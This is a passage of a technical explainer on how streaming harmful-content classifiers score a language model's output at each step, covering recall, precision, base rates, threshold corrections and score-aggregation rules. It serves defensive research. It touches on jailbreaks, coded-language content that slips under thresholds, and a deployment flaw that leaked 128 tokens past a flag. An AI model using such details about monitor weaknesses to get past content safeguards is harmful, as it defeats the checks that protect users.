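# Recall and precision when a harmful-content classifier checks a model's output at every step

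## How a classifier monitors text as it is generated

A large language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each decoding step, the model processes the user's prompt and everything it has written so far, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and appends it to the text. A long answer takes thousands of these steps, and most chat products stream it, showing each token to the user as it arrives.

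Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users get past that training with prompts called jailbreaks. Many providers therefore add a harmful-content classifier, which scores how harmful the text looks and stops the output if the score is too high. A classifier that scores the text again at every step, or every few steps, has many chances to be wrong about one response, so its error rates differ from those of a classifier that reads the finished text once.

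### Why the verdict has to come early

The simplest filter checks a response only after the model has finished writing it, which Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) call full detection in *From Judgment to Interference*. If the provider streams the text as the model writes it, the user reads the harmful part before the provider withdraws it. If the provider holds the text back, every user waits for the whole answer, including the great majority who asked for nothing harmful. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) list streaming and a short wait for the first token among the requirements for deploying a safeguard. Checking only at the end also wastes computation, because the model finishes writing responses that the filter then rejects.

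Amazon's cloud service, AWS, lets customers choose between delaying text and risking that users see harmful text. In the synchronous mode described in AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the service holds each chunk of text until it has been scanned. In asynchronous mode, it sends chunks immediately and blocks only those that come after a detection, so the user may see some harmful text first. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a small buffer and checks each sentence while the model writes the next, so the user waits noticeably only for the first sentence. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each token before releasing it.

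A correct flag is less useful if the system is slow to act on it. During Anthropic's tests, a flaw in the deployment code let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the output. One participant submitted what at first looked like a jailbreak that worked on every question, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to this flaw, not to a classifier error.

### Three kinds of classifier

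One way to get a score at each token is to fine-tune a separate language model as a classifier. Sharma and colleagues add a "value head" to such a model, a small layer that turns its internal state at each token into one number. That number estimates how likely the complete response is to be harmful, based on the text so far. The classifier stores its intermediate results, so it only has to process each new token instead of rereading the whole text. It is still a second language model running beside the first, and in their improved system the classifiers added a 23.7% inference overhead. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an open model of this type, which labels every token safe, controversial or unsafe.

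An activation probe does away with the second model. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations, which the model normally uses and discards. A probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. In its simplest form it multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

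score at step *t* = σ(*w* · *a*ₜ + *b*)

Here *a*ₜ stands for the activations at step *t*, *w* and *b* are learned, and σ is the squeezing function. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each. A small external guard with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations per token, some 20,000 times as many. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the extra information as requiring almost no additional computation.

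Google DeepMind has deployed probes against cyber-attack requests in its Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The paper's experiments score only the user's input, not the model's output. *PGuard* (2026), from a group at Alibaba, covers both. It added between 0.82% and 2.26% to the total running time of a model with 122 billion parameters, and an operator can reduce the added computation further by requesting a score only once every few tokens. A probe needs access to the monitored model's internals, which customers who rent the model through an interface usually don't have.

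The remaining option is to take a guard model that judges whole passages and run it repeatedly on the text so far. Yu and colleagues run theirs at the end of each sentence. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, run Llama Guard, an open safety classifier from Meta, after each turn of a conversation. This works with any model, but without caching the guard has to reprocess the earlier text at every check, and if it was trained only on complete texts, partial ones are unlike its training data.

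The boundaries between the three are not sharp. Cunningham and colleagues describe Anthropic's "exchange classifier", a separate fine-tuned model that reads the output together with the prompt and scores new tokens in batches. Yu and colleagues represent all such guards by their schedules, where a schedule is the list of positions in the text at which a guard runs. For a response of 600 tokens in 25 sentences, a token-level guard runs 600 times, a sentence-level guard 25 times, and a guard that waits for the end once. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* gives a default of one check every 50 characters for its agent service, and customers can set the interval as low as one character.

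### Scores, thresholds and errors

Every classifier produces a step score at each check, and from here on a higher score always means more harmful text. (Schirmer and colleagues use the probability that the text is safe, so they flag text when the score falls too low.) The threshold is the score above which the filter flags the text. Under the most common rule, the any-step rule, the filter flags a response if its score exceeds the threshold at any step. This is equivalent to comparing the threshold with the running maximum, which is the highest score so far.

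A flag on a harmful response is a true positive, and a flag on a harmless one is a false positive. An unflagged harmless response is a true negative, and an unflagged harmful one is a false negative, or miss. Recall, which statisticians call power, is the share of harmful responses that the filter flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful.

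Here are made-up scores for four responses, each checked six times.

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe (harmless) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Advice on storing bleach (harmless) | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Open instructions for a poison (harmful) | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| The same in coded language (harmful) | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

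With the threshold at 0.5, the filter catches both harmful responses, so recall is 100%. It also flags the advice on bleach, which is one of the two harmless responses, so the false positive rate is 50%. The score for that response jumps at the third check, when the model writes the name of the gas that bleach and ammonia give off, and drops after it writes the warning to keep them apart. Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes the false positive, but the filter then misses the coded poison recipe, and recall falls to 50%. At 0.9 the filter still catches the open instructions, but at the sixth check instead of the fourth, when the model has written nearly everything.

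A recall figure means little without the false positive rate. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that safety classifiers were more accurate overall when they reasoned in writing before answering. But at a false positive rate of 1%, one fine-tuned classifier caught 40.0% of the harmful cases without reasoning and 13.8% with it. Deployed filters often have to run at rates below 1%, so choosing by overall accuracy would have meant picking the worse filter.

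### A stop is final

The bleach example's last score is 0.12, so a classifier that looked only at the finished text would have let it through. With the threshold at 0.5, the final scores in the table sort all four responses correctly. A streaming filter, however, cuts the advice off at the third check, so the reassuring second half is never generated. In their account of training, Sharma and colleagues note that the provider cannot retract the decision to stop, so the rest of the response counts as harmful whatever it would have contained.

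A "harmless so far" verdict is provisional because the next check can overturn it, but a "harmful" verdict is final. A filter that misses harmful content at one step may still catch it twenty tokens later, while a single score that is too high on harmless text is enough to flag the whole response. The filter also has to decide without seeing later text that could clarify the meaning. *FreoStream* (2026) gives this missing text as the reason streaming guards block sensitive but harmless material and are less robust to jailbreaks. The loss in accuracy depends on the guard. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the streaming models score only about two points lower on average than their whole-text counterparts on F1, a measure out of 100 that combines recall and precision. That comparison required two unsafe tokens in a row before a flag, to avoid flagging text because of a single stray token.

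When a classifier flags text, the operator can stop the output, log the flag, or send the text to a person. In Anthropic's newer system, a flag from the lightweight probe only triggers a more accurate classifier. If that flag is mistaken, the system uses some extra compute and the user never notices.

### What to count

Because a single score can stop a response, the error rate per check is a poor measure of what users experience. Suppose an evaluator runs a filter over 1,000 stored harmless responses of 500 tokens each, scoring every token and never stopping. Of the 500,000 checks, 100 cross the threshold, all within 20 responses. The responses belong to 250 conversations, 15 of which contain a flag, and to 100 users, 12 of whom would have encountered one. The filter's false positive rate is 0.02% per step, 2% per response, 6% per conversation and 12% per user. All four figures are correct,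 so a published rate is hard to interpret unless the developer states its unit.

Published results mix units. Cunningham and colleagues define their flag rate as the share of *queries* refused, but they compare it with the earlier figure from Sharma and colleagues, who measured the rise in refusals on a sample of 5,000 *conversations*. A conversation can contain many queries and so has more chances to include a refusal, though the comparison may well be fair.

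Yu and colleagues report that WildGuard, an open guard model, reaches an F1 of 95.4 on their own test set when it checks complete responses. When it checks the same kind of material sentence by sentence, and a single flag is enough to mark a response as harmful, it wrongly flags 45.15% of the safe responses. F1 and false positive rate are different measures, so the two figures can't be compared directly, but the high F1 on complete responses gives no indication that the filter would interrupt nearly half of all harmless answers.

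### Why precision collapses when harm is rare

Recall and the false positive rate each look at one kind of response, harmful or harmless. Precision mixes the two, so it also depends on the base rate, the share of all responses that are harmful:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all traffic that the filter flags rightly. The denominator adds the share that it flags wrongly.

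Test sets often hold about as many harmful examples as harmless ones. On a balanced set, a filter with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% has a precision of 95%. If only 1 in 10,000 responses to real users is harmful, a million responses include 100 harmful ones, and the filter catches 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 999,900, which is 49,995. Its precision falls to 95 out of 50,090, or about 0.19%, although its recall and false positive rate haven't changed. The filter interrupts more than 500 harmless responses for each harmful one it stops. To make half of its flags correct at the same recall, the developer would have to reduce the false positive rate to about 1 in 10,500.

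Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) corrects for it by computing precision at a base rate of 8%, an estimate of how many real queries are malicious, which the paper acknowledges is only a proxy for how often models misbehave. At 8%, the filter above would have a precision of about 62%. For a filter that targets one narrow danger, such as chemical weapons, the base rate will be far lower. Kramár and colleagues account for the rarity of attacks when they choose a threshold, and weight a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

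The precision that the formula gives depends on the false positive rate, which in turn depends on which harmless text the evaluator collected. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, but 6.71% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. The false positive rate must also be in the same unit as the base rate. If the base rate counts responses, the formula needs the response-level false positive rate, which rises with the number of checks. Using a step-level rate instead will make the precision look far better than it is.

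## Why checking at every step raises the false positive rate

Under the any-step rule, extra checks at a fixed threshold can raise the response-level false positive rate but never lower it. How quickly it rises depends on how strongly the checks' results are correlated.

### Independent checks

The arithmetic is simplest if every check on harmless text has the same probability *p* of crossing the threshold, and the result of one check carries no information about the others. The filter passes the text at any one check with probability 1 − *p*. To pass the whole response it has to do so *T* times in a row, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. In all other cases it flags the response, so

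response-level false positive rate = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*

A step-level rate of 0.01%, or one false alarm in 10,000 checks, sounds excellent. With one check per token, it gives these response-level rates:

| Length of response | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 4.9% |
| 5,000 tokens | 39% |
| 50,000 tokens | over 99% |

For short responses, the false positive rate per response is close to *T* × *p* (here 500 × 0.01% = 5%), because two false alarms rarely occur in the same response. As responses get longer, the rate grows more slowly because it can't exceed 100%.

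The formula also gives the false positive rate per check, *p*, that meets a target for whole responses. If a developer accepts flags on 0.1% of harmless responses, and each response gets 1,000 independent checks, *p* must be 1 − 0.999^(1/1000), or about one false alarm per million checks.

Checking at every step creates what statisticians call the multiple comparisons problem. A researcher who runs independent tests on 20 harmless food additives, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of wrongly flagging at least one as dangerous. The probability of at least one false alarm in a group of tests is the family-wise error rate. For a streaming filter, the group is all the checks on one response.

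### Overlapping checks

A real filter's checks are far from independent. At token 301 the classifier reads the same text as at token 300, plus one more token, and usually gives nearly the same score. Without independence the formula no longer holds, but the response-level rate still has limits:

largest single-step rate ≤ response-level rate ≤ sum of all the step-level rates

The response-level false positive rate is at least the highest step-level rate, because a response that crosses the threshold at that step is flagged. It is at most the sum of the step-level rates, a limit known as the union bound. The sum can exceed the true rate because it counts a flagged response once for every crossing. With 500 checks at 0.01% each, the response-level rate is between 0.01% and 5%. Both limits hold even when the step-level rates differ, which is useful because, as Schirmer and colleagues point out,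 a score may depend systematically on the step.

How tightly the crossings cluster determines where the false positive rate falls between the limits. The rate equals the average number of crossings per harmless response divided by the average number per *flagged* harmless response. In the earlier example of 1,000 stored responses of 500 tokens, 100 crossings fell within 20 responses. That is 0.1 crossings per response and five per flagged response, so the rate is 0.1 / 5 = 2%. If the same 100 crossings had been independent, the filter would have flagged about 95 responses instead of 20.

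False positives cluster partly because consecutive checks share text. Suppose a 500-token response consists of ten blocks of 50 tokens, with identical scores within a block and independent scores between blocks. The filter then has only ten independent chances of a false positive. At a step-level rate of 0.01%, it flags about 0.1% of harmless responses, rather than the 4.9% it would flag if all 500 checks were independent. The effective number of independent checks is the number that would produce the same response-level rate, which is ten in this example. For the 1,000 stored responses, it is about 101.

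Crossings also cluster because some harmless responses are much harder to classify than others. Suppose 99% of harmless responses resemble the bread recipe and never cross the threshold, while the other 1% discuss poisons or explosives and cross it at 1% of checks. The average step-level rate is again 0.01%, but the filter flags 0.99% of harmless responses at 500 tokens and only 1% at 50,000, where the independence formula predicts over 99%. The average also doesn't show that people with a legitimate interest in poisons or explosives are interrupted almost every time.

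The independence formula is especially misleading when used to choose how often to check. Amazon's agent service checks every 50 characters by default, so a 2,500-character answer gets 50 checks. If each check has a 0.1% false positive rate, the formula gives a rate of 4.9% for the whole response. If the customer sets the interval to one character, the formula gives 92%, although the answer is the same and consecutive checks cover text that differs by only one character. More frequent checks can catch brief spikes in the classifier's score that less frequent ones miss, but they don't create fifty times as many independent chances of a false positive.

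The number of checks also does not predict which of two guards will flag more harmless text. Yu and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen3Guard on their own test set. The version built to judge complete texts, which they ran once per sentence, wrongly flagged 45.39% of safe responses. The streaming version, which labels every token, wrongly flagged 12.59%. The difference in their training evidently mattered more than the number of checks.

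### Correcting the threshold

The usual remedy for multiple comparisons is to make each test stricter. If a developer wants a response-level false positive rate of at most α over *T* checks, the Bonferroni correction limits each check's rate to α/*T*. This follows from the union bound, so it holds however the checks depend on one another. The Šidák correction instead solves the independence formula for *p*, which gives *p* = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/*T*). For ten checks and a limit of 5%, Bonferroni allows 0.5% per check and Šidák 0.512%. For 1,000 checks and a limit of 0.1%, both allow about one in a million.

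When scores overlap, both corrections are too strict. In the ten-block example, with a limit of 0.1% over 500 checks, the Bonferroni correction sets the false positive rate for each check at one in 500,000. Because there are only ten separate chances of a false positive, the filter flags about 0.002% of harmless responses, a fiftieth of the developer's limit. A rate of one in 10,000 per check would have been enough to meet that limit.

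Geneticists have the same difficulty when they test many neighbouring DNA variants, many of which people inherit together. *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS* reports that the Bonferroni correction's actual error rate often falls far below its target in such data, which reduces statistical power, and that adjusting for the effective number of tests recovers some of that power.

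That number is hard to estimate, though. *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* lists several formulas based on the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which indicate how many separate patterns the tests contain. In the ten-block example, one formula gives the correct answer, 10, and another gives 451. Estimates can also be too low. *A genome-wide scan statistic framework for whole-genome sequence data analysis* warns that one estimation method relies on an assumption that may fail, in which case the error rate can exceed its target. A developer with enough harmless responses can avoid the estimate by setting the threshold from the highest score in each response.

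### What a higher threshold costs

The price of a stricter limit is missed harm. Suppose step scores on harmless text follow a normal distribution, and measure them in standard deviations above their average. For a single check with a false positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold is 3.09. To keep the response-level rate at 0.1% over more checks, all independent, the developer has to raise it:

| Independent checks | Threshold (standard deviations) |
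|---|---|
| 1 | 3.09 |
| 10 | 3.72 |
| 100 | 4.26 |
| 1,000 | 4.75 |
| 10,000 | 5.20 |

If scores on harmless text follow a normal distribution, each tenfold increase in checks raises the threshold needed to hold the false positive rate steady by roughly half a standard deviation, and by a little less each time. Real scores may not follow this distribution. If very high scores are more common than it implies, the threshold has to rise faster.

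Suppose a harmful passage raises the average score to 4, with the same spread. A single check catches the passage 82% of the time with a threshold of 3.09, but only 23% of the time with a threshold of 4.75.

An unnecessary correction does similar harm. In the ten-block example, the right threshold is 3.72, which a block of harmful text crosses 61% of the time. Bonferroni's threshold for 500 checks is 4.61, which the same block crosses 27% of the time. The developer loses more than half the recall to prevent false positives that mostly would not have happened.

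### Harmful text gets more chances too

The drop to 23% assumes that the harmful passage affects only one of the 1,000 checks. Usually it affects more, and each one is another chance to catch it. The next table continues the example, assuming independent checks and a base rate of 1 harmful response in 1,000.

| Checks | Checks on harmful passage | Threshold | False positive rate | Recall | Precision |
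|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.09 | 0.1% | 82% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 3.09 | 63% | 93% | 0.15% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.75 | 0.1% | 23% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 4.75 | 0.1% | 92% | 48% |

In the second row, the developer adds checks without changing the threshold, and the filter flags most harmless responses. Recall also rises, partly because some of the 999 checks on the harmless parts of a harmful response cross the threshold by chance. In the third row, the false positive rate is back to its original level, but recall is much lower. In the last row, the harmful passage spans ten checks, and the repeated filter has higher recall and precision than the single check at the same false positive rate. The two perform about equally when the passage spans seven checks. However, if the ten scores on the harmful passage rose and fell together, the filter would in effect have only one chance to catch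 it, and recall would stay near 23%.

Whether checking at every step helps depends on the trade-off between recall and false positives across all thresholds. Plotting recall against the false positive rate at each threshold gives a curve. A common summary is the area under this curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful response scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for random guessing. Flagging a response when any step crosses the threshold, instead of checking once at the end, replaces the final score with the highest score so far. This gives a new curve, which may be better or worse than the old one.

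The problem is worse for the four made-up responses in the earlier table. Their final scores ranked them correctly, but the harmless advice on bleach had a higher running maximum (0.64) than the coded poison recipe (0.58), so no threshold on the maximum separates the harmful responses from the harmless ones.

In *TRACE*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured both versions of the curve for a real classifier. They built their own implementation of Kelp, a classifier that reads the monitored model's activations, and scored each response once by its last token and once by its running maximum, with a threshold of 0.5 both times. The responses came from three language models given prompts from two safety datasets, WildGuard and S-Eval. The false positive rate rose in all six combinations of model and dataset, for example from 2.6% to 7.5% for Qwen on WildGuard and from 7.7% to 12.2% for Llama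 on S-Eval. AUROC hardly changed, by at most 0.006 in any combination. It went from 0.980 to 0.975 for Qwen on WildGuard and from 0.977 to 0.978 for Llama on S-Eval.

Most of the increase in false positives, then, came from keeping the same threshold, and a higher threshold would have prevented much of it. But AUROC averages over the whole curve, including false positive rates that no developer would accept. Average precision, which gives more weight to the highest-scoring responses, fell from 0.894 to 0.873 in the Qwen case, so the curve got somewhat worse in the range that matters for a filter.

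### When precision falls

At a given base rate, precision depends only on the ratio of recall to the false positive rate, so it falls whenever extra checks multiply the false positive rate by more than they multiply recall. A filter that catches 82% of harmful responses can increase its recall by a factor of 1.22 at most, while a false positive rate of 0.1% can grow a thousandfold. Adding checks without raising the threshold will therefore usually reduce precision. The exceptions are filters whose recall was low to begin with, and filters whose new checks flag hardly any harmless text that the old ones didn't.

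On Garg and colleagues' Qwen test set, switching from the last token's score to the running maximum raised the false positive rate by a larger factor than recall, as is usual. Recall rose from about 82% to 93%, a factor of 1.13, while the false positive rate grew by a factor of 2.9. Precision fell from about 86% to 71% on this set, which contains 284 harmful and 1,441 harmless responses. If only 1 response in 1,000 were harmful, precision would have fallen from about 3% to 1%. The recall and precision figures were calculated from the published F1 scores and false positive rates.

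If the developer raises the threshold to keep the false positive rate the same, precision falls only if recall falls. Recall is most likely to fall when harm is brief, or when the classifier has only one real chance to detect each harmful passage.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on physics solutions in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. Eight language models looked for errors in 237 solutions that three language models had written in numbered steps. The checkers first judged each solution as a whole. In another condition, they saw one new step at a time, judged only that step, and flagged the solution if they objected to any step. They therefore had 20 chances to raise a false alarm on an error-free solution of 20 steps, but essentially one chance to catch a given error. The checkers missed 38.3% of faulty solutions when they judged whole solutions and 42.2%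 when they judged step by step.

In the step-by-step condition, the checkers flagged between about 3% and 82% of the error-free solutions. The average false positive rate barely changed, from roughly 34% to 35%, judging by the accuracy figures that Yeadon and colleagues report. The checkers must have been less likely to flag a single step than a whole solution. They also couldn't see any later steps in this condition, so the extra misses may have come from the missing context rather than the repetition.

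### Long responses

If every check has a similar false positive rate, most false positives will be long responses. Suppose half of all harmless responses have 100 tokens and half have 1,900, and each token is checked independently with a 0.01% chance of a false positive. The filter flags 1% of the short responses and 17% of the long ones. The overall rate is about 9%, but 95% of the wrongly flagged responses are long. Garg and colleagues found this pattern in both their own classifier and Kelp. On S-Eval, most false positives were in the longest fifth of harmless responses, but the pattern was less consistent on WildGuard. Longer answers may also cover more sensitive topics, so the number of checks may not fully explain the pattern.

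A bad classifier can also look good if the harmful responses in a test set are longer than the harmless ones. Under the any-step rule with a step-level rate of 0.01%, a classifier that assigns random scores would flag 39% of harmful responses that are 5,000 tokens long and 4.9% of harmless responses that are 500 tokens long. Its AUROC would be 0.91, because the highest of the 5,500 scores in a pair of harmful and harmless responses has a 10 in 11 chance of falling in the longer one. Safety test sets are prone to this problem because many of their harmless responses are refusals, which tend to be short.

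*RESCUE* (2026), a study of systems that monitor robots for failure, found an extreme case. All 262 failures in its data ended when the robot ran out of time at 220 steps, and a monitor that only measured running time reached an AUROC of 1.000. The number of steps since the robot last made progress reached 0.979, but only 0.637 after the researchers controlled for running time. A fair comparison for a text filter needs harmful and harmless responses of similar length.

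### Repeated looks at a clinical trial

Medical statisticians worked on a closely related problem decades before streaming filters existed. In a trial comparing two treatments, doctors want to stop early if one is clearly better, so they analyse the results every few months. If the treatments are equally good, each analysis is another chance to mistake random variation for a real difference.

Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that 33 analysed their results while the trial was running. Most had no agreed rule for stopping. He also gave the probability of at least one false alarm when every analysis uses the conventional 5% limit. The table compares his figures with the independence formula and adds the effective number of independent tests they imply.

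| Analyses | If independent | Pocock's figure | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 14% | 2.9 |
| 10 | 40% | 19% | 4.1 |
| 100 | 99% | 37% | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 53% | 14.7 |

A thousand analyses carry about the same chance of a false alarm as 15 independent ones, because each analysis includes all the earlier patients. But that chance keeps rising as analyses are added, and with unlimited analyses a false alarm is certain.

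Pocock's remedy was to use a stricter limit for every analysis. For ten analyses with an overall limit of 5%, each can use 1.06%, about twice the Bonferroni limit. He applied the method to a lymphoma trial with five analyses, each with a limit of 1.58%. At the last analysis, the difference between the treatments was significant at 5% but not at 1.58%, and he judged the result interesting but inconclusive. Ten analyses count as 4.1 independent tests when each uses a 5% limit, but as 4.8 when each uses 1.06%. A developer who estimates this effective number at a lenient threshold will therefore tend to underestimate it at a strict one.

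The same reasoning applies to a filter, but Pocock's numbers don't. He could calculate them because the design of a trial determines how strongly successive analyses depend on each other. If one analysis covers 50 patients and a later one covers those 50 plus 50 more, half of the later data was already in the earlier analysis. A filter has no such design to determine how strongly a classifier's scores at successive steps depend on each other. Some classifiers' scores change slowly, while others' jump at a single word, so developers have to use real responses to measure the dependence.

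Trial planners also know roughly how many analyses they will make. Pocock's method requires them to fix the number in advance, and *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guidance on reporting trials, says that the trial's protocol should set out the adjustment. The number of checks on a model's output isn't known in advance, because a response that has reached token 50 could end at token 60 or 6,000. A threshold that suits the average length will be too strict for short responses and too lenient for long ones. Some newer statistical tests, including those based on e-processes, control the false positive rate however long the checking continues.

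The most basic difference from a trial is that "this response is harmless" describes the finished text, whereas "the treatments are equally good" is either true or false from the first patient to the last. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) also judges an AI agent's multi-step run by how it ends. It counts a flag at any step as a false alarm if the run would have ended in a correct answer. In one of its tests, on a set of general-knowledge questions, flagging a run if its estimated probability of success ever dropped below 40% stopped 60% of the runs that would have succeeded.

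A partial response can reasonably look dangerous and still turn out harmless, as the advice on bleach did. Scoring the same words again would give the same 0.64, unlike the random fluctuations that mislead a trial. But a flag on a harmful response counts as correct even if it comes before any harmful text. Garg and colleagues, who train on labels for whole responses only, note that their score may cross the threshold at a different point from where the harm begins.

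## Ways of combining step scores into one decision

The running maximum couldn't sort the four made-up responses correctly because it kept only the highest score from each. A filter can combine the same scores in other ways before comparing the result with a threshold. Most of these rules add very little overhead because they store only a few numbers between steps, but the choice of rule can greatly change the results. In a Google DeepMind test on very long prompts, one rule missed 99% of the attacks, while another caught them all but also flagged 82% of the harmless prompts.

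In the formulas below, *s*₁ is the first step score and *s*ₜ is the latest.

### Counting flags

The any-step rule flags a response at step *t* if

max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ) > threshold

*PGuard* applies this rule across categories as well as steps. Its classifier distinguishes 29 kinds of risk with separate thresholds, and flags a token if the probability of any risk exceeds that risk's threshold. Each extra category adds another chance of a false positive, as each extra step does. In accuracy tests, the classifier reported a score only at every tenth token, because risk usually shows in phrases or passages rather than single tokens.

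*NExT-Guard* (2026) also uses the any-step rule to compare streaming filters, but each filter triggers by its own default rule. The results therefore reflect these rules as well as the classifiers.

A simple way to make the any-step rule less jumpy is to require more than one flag. Li and colleagues call their version Delay-*k*. The filter stops the response at step *t* if

(number of scores among *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ at or above the threshold) ≥ *k*

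With *k* = 1, this is the any-step rule. The flagged tokens don't have to be adjacent, which suits how Li and colleagues labelled their training data. In harmful sentences they marked only the words that carry meaning, such as nouns and verbs, and not words like "of" and "the", so even a thoroughly harmful passage should produce flags with gaps.

As *k* increased, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. About 44% of the responses in the dataset are harmful, so these figures imply that the false positive rate fell from roughly 15% to 1.5%. If only 1 response in 1,000 were harmful, the same increase in *k* would raise precision from about 0.7% to 6%. They used validation data to choose *k* from 1 to 10. They suggest a small *k* for a children's filter and say a customer service bot can use a larger one.

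Delay-*k* works poorly on long responses because its count never goes back to zero. If each token of harmless text has an independent 0.1% chance of crossing the threshold and *k* is 5, the filter flags 0.4% of harmless responses with 1,000 tokens, but 97% of those with 10,000. A developer could avoid this by counting only the recent tokens that crossed the threshold.

Requiring *k* flags in a row also solves the problem, because a single low score restarts the count. The filter flags the response at step *t* if

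min(*s*ₜ₋ₖ₊₁, …, *s*ₜ) > threshold

The streaming version of Qwen3Guard used this rule with *k* = 2 in the comparison described earlier, counting tokens labelled either unsafe or controversial. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* calls this "debouncing", an electronics term for ignoring the brief flicker of a switch as its contacts settle. The rule suits a classifier whose scores stay high once the text has become harmful. Qwen3Guard's training encourages this by giving every token after the first harmful one the harmful label. The rule would work badly with labels like those of Li and colleagues, where an ordinary "the" can interrupt a run of flags.

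### Averaging the scores

Counting rules ignore how far a score is above or below the threshold. Averages use that information. The simplest is the mean over the whole response:

(*s*₁ + … + *s*ₜ) / *t*

A filter can compute it once at the end or update it at every step. A sliding-window mean covers only the last *n* tokens:

(*s*ₜ₋ₙ₊₁ + … + *s*ₜ) / *n*

The filter flags the response if this average exceeds the threshold at any step, so the rule is still a running maximum, but of averages instead of single scores. Cunningham and colleagues used a window of 16 tokens when they trained Anthropic's probe. They explain that without averaging, one token with a spuriously high score could flag a whole exchange, and they expect harmful text to give consistent evidence over several tokens.

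At the start of a text, there are too few tokens to fill the averaging window. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe from the company Reflection AI whose optional smoothing averages the scores of however many tokens there are so far. The first average is therefore a single score, and a spike there isn't smoothed. Cunningham and colleagues instead left the first 15 positions out of training, except in texts shorter than the window.

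When running the probe, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the sliding window with an exponential moving average, or EMA:

*e*ₜ = α*s*ₜ + (1 − α)*e*ₜ₋₁

Each new score gets the weight α, and each step multiplies the weight of every older score by 1 − α. The filter flags the response if the highest *e*ₜ so far exceeds the threshold. They switched from a 16-token window to an EMA for convenience, since the window requires the system to store 16 scores for every response in progress and an EMA requires only one number.

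A smaller α smooths more. If the noise in the scores is independent, an EMA reduces it as much as a plain average of (2 − α)/α tokens would. Kramár and colleagues tested an EMA with α = 0.5, which is equivalent to averaging three tokens, so it should behave much like the raw maximum. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses α = 0.1, which is equivalent to averaging 19 tokens.

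The result also depends on whether the filter averages logits or probabilities. A logit is the probe's sum before the squeezing function turns it into a probability. Cunningham et al. and Alfano et al. both average logits. Suppose 15 tokens have a logit of −2 (a probability of 12%) and the sixteenth has a logit of 40 (practically 100%). The average logit is about 0.6, or a probability of 65%, while the average of the probabilities is 17%. A single extreme token can therefore shift the result more when the filter averages logits.

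Here is how the rules rank the four made-up responses from the first section. The middle columns give the highest value at any check.

| Response | Running maximum | Three-check average | EMA (α = 0.5) | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe (harmless) | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Advice on storing bleach (harmless) | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Open instructions for a poison (harmful) | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
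| The same in coded language (harmful) | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.39 |

Every rule except the running maximum scores both harmful responses above both harmless ones. With a threshold of 0.5, the three-check average, the EMA and the rule of two flags in a row classify all four correctly. The whole-response average needs a lower threshold, such as 0.3. These rules flag harmful responses later than the running maximum does. For the open instructions, the running maximum crosses 0.5 at the fourth check and the three-check average at the fifth.

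### Weighted averages

Some rules fall between the average and the maximum. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tested one that gives high scores more weight:

sum of exp(*s*ᵢ/φ) × *s*ᵢ over all tokens, divided by the sum of exp(*s*ᵢ/φ)

The temperature φ controls how much more weight higher scores get. When φ is very large, all tokens count equally and the result is the ordinary mean. When φ is close to zero, the highest score gets nearly all the weight and the result is the maximum.

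An attention probe learns the weights separately from the scores. For each token it computes a weight *g*ᵢ, which sets how much the token counts, and a score *s*ᵢ, which indicates how harmful it looks:

(*g*₁*s*₁ + … + *g*ₜ*s*ₜ) / (*g*₁ + … + *g*ₜ)

The probe can learn to give a word like "exploit" a large weight and still score it low when the context is innocent. Updating this average takes little compute, because the system only keeps the two sums and adds one term to each at every step. Most attention probes have several "heads", each with its own weights and scores, and add up the results.

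Kramár and colleagues combined attention with a sliding window. Their rule computes the attention-weighted average of the last ten tokens,

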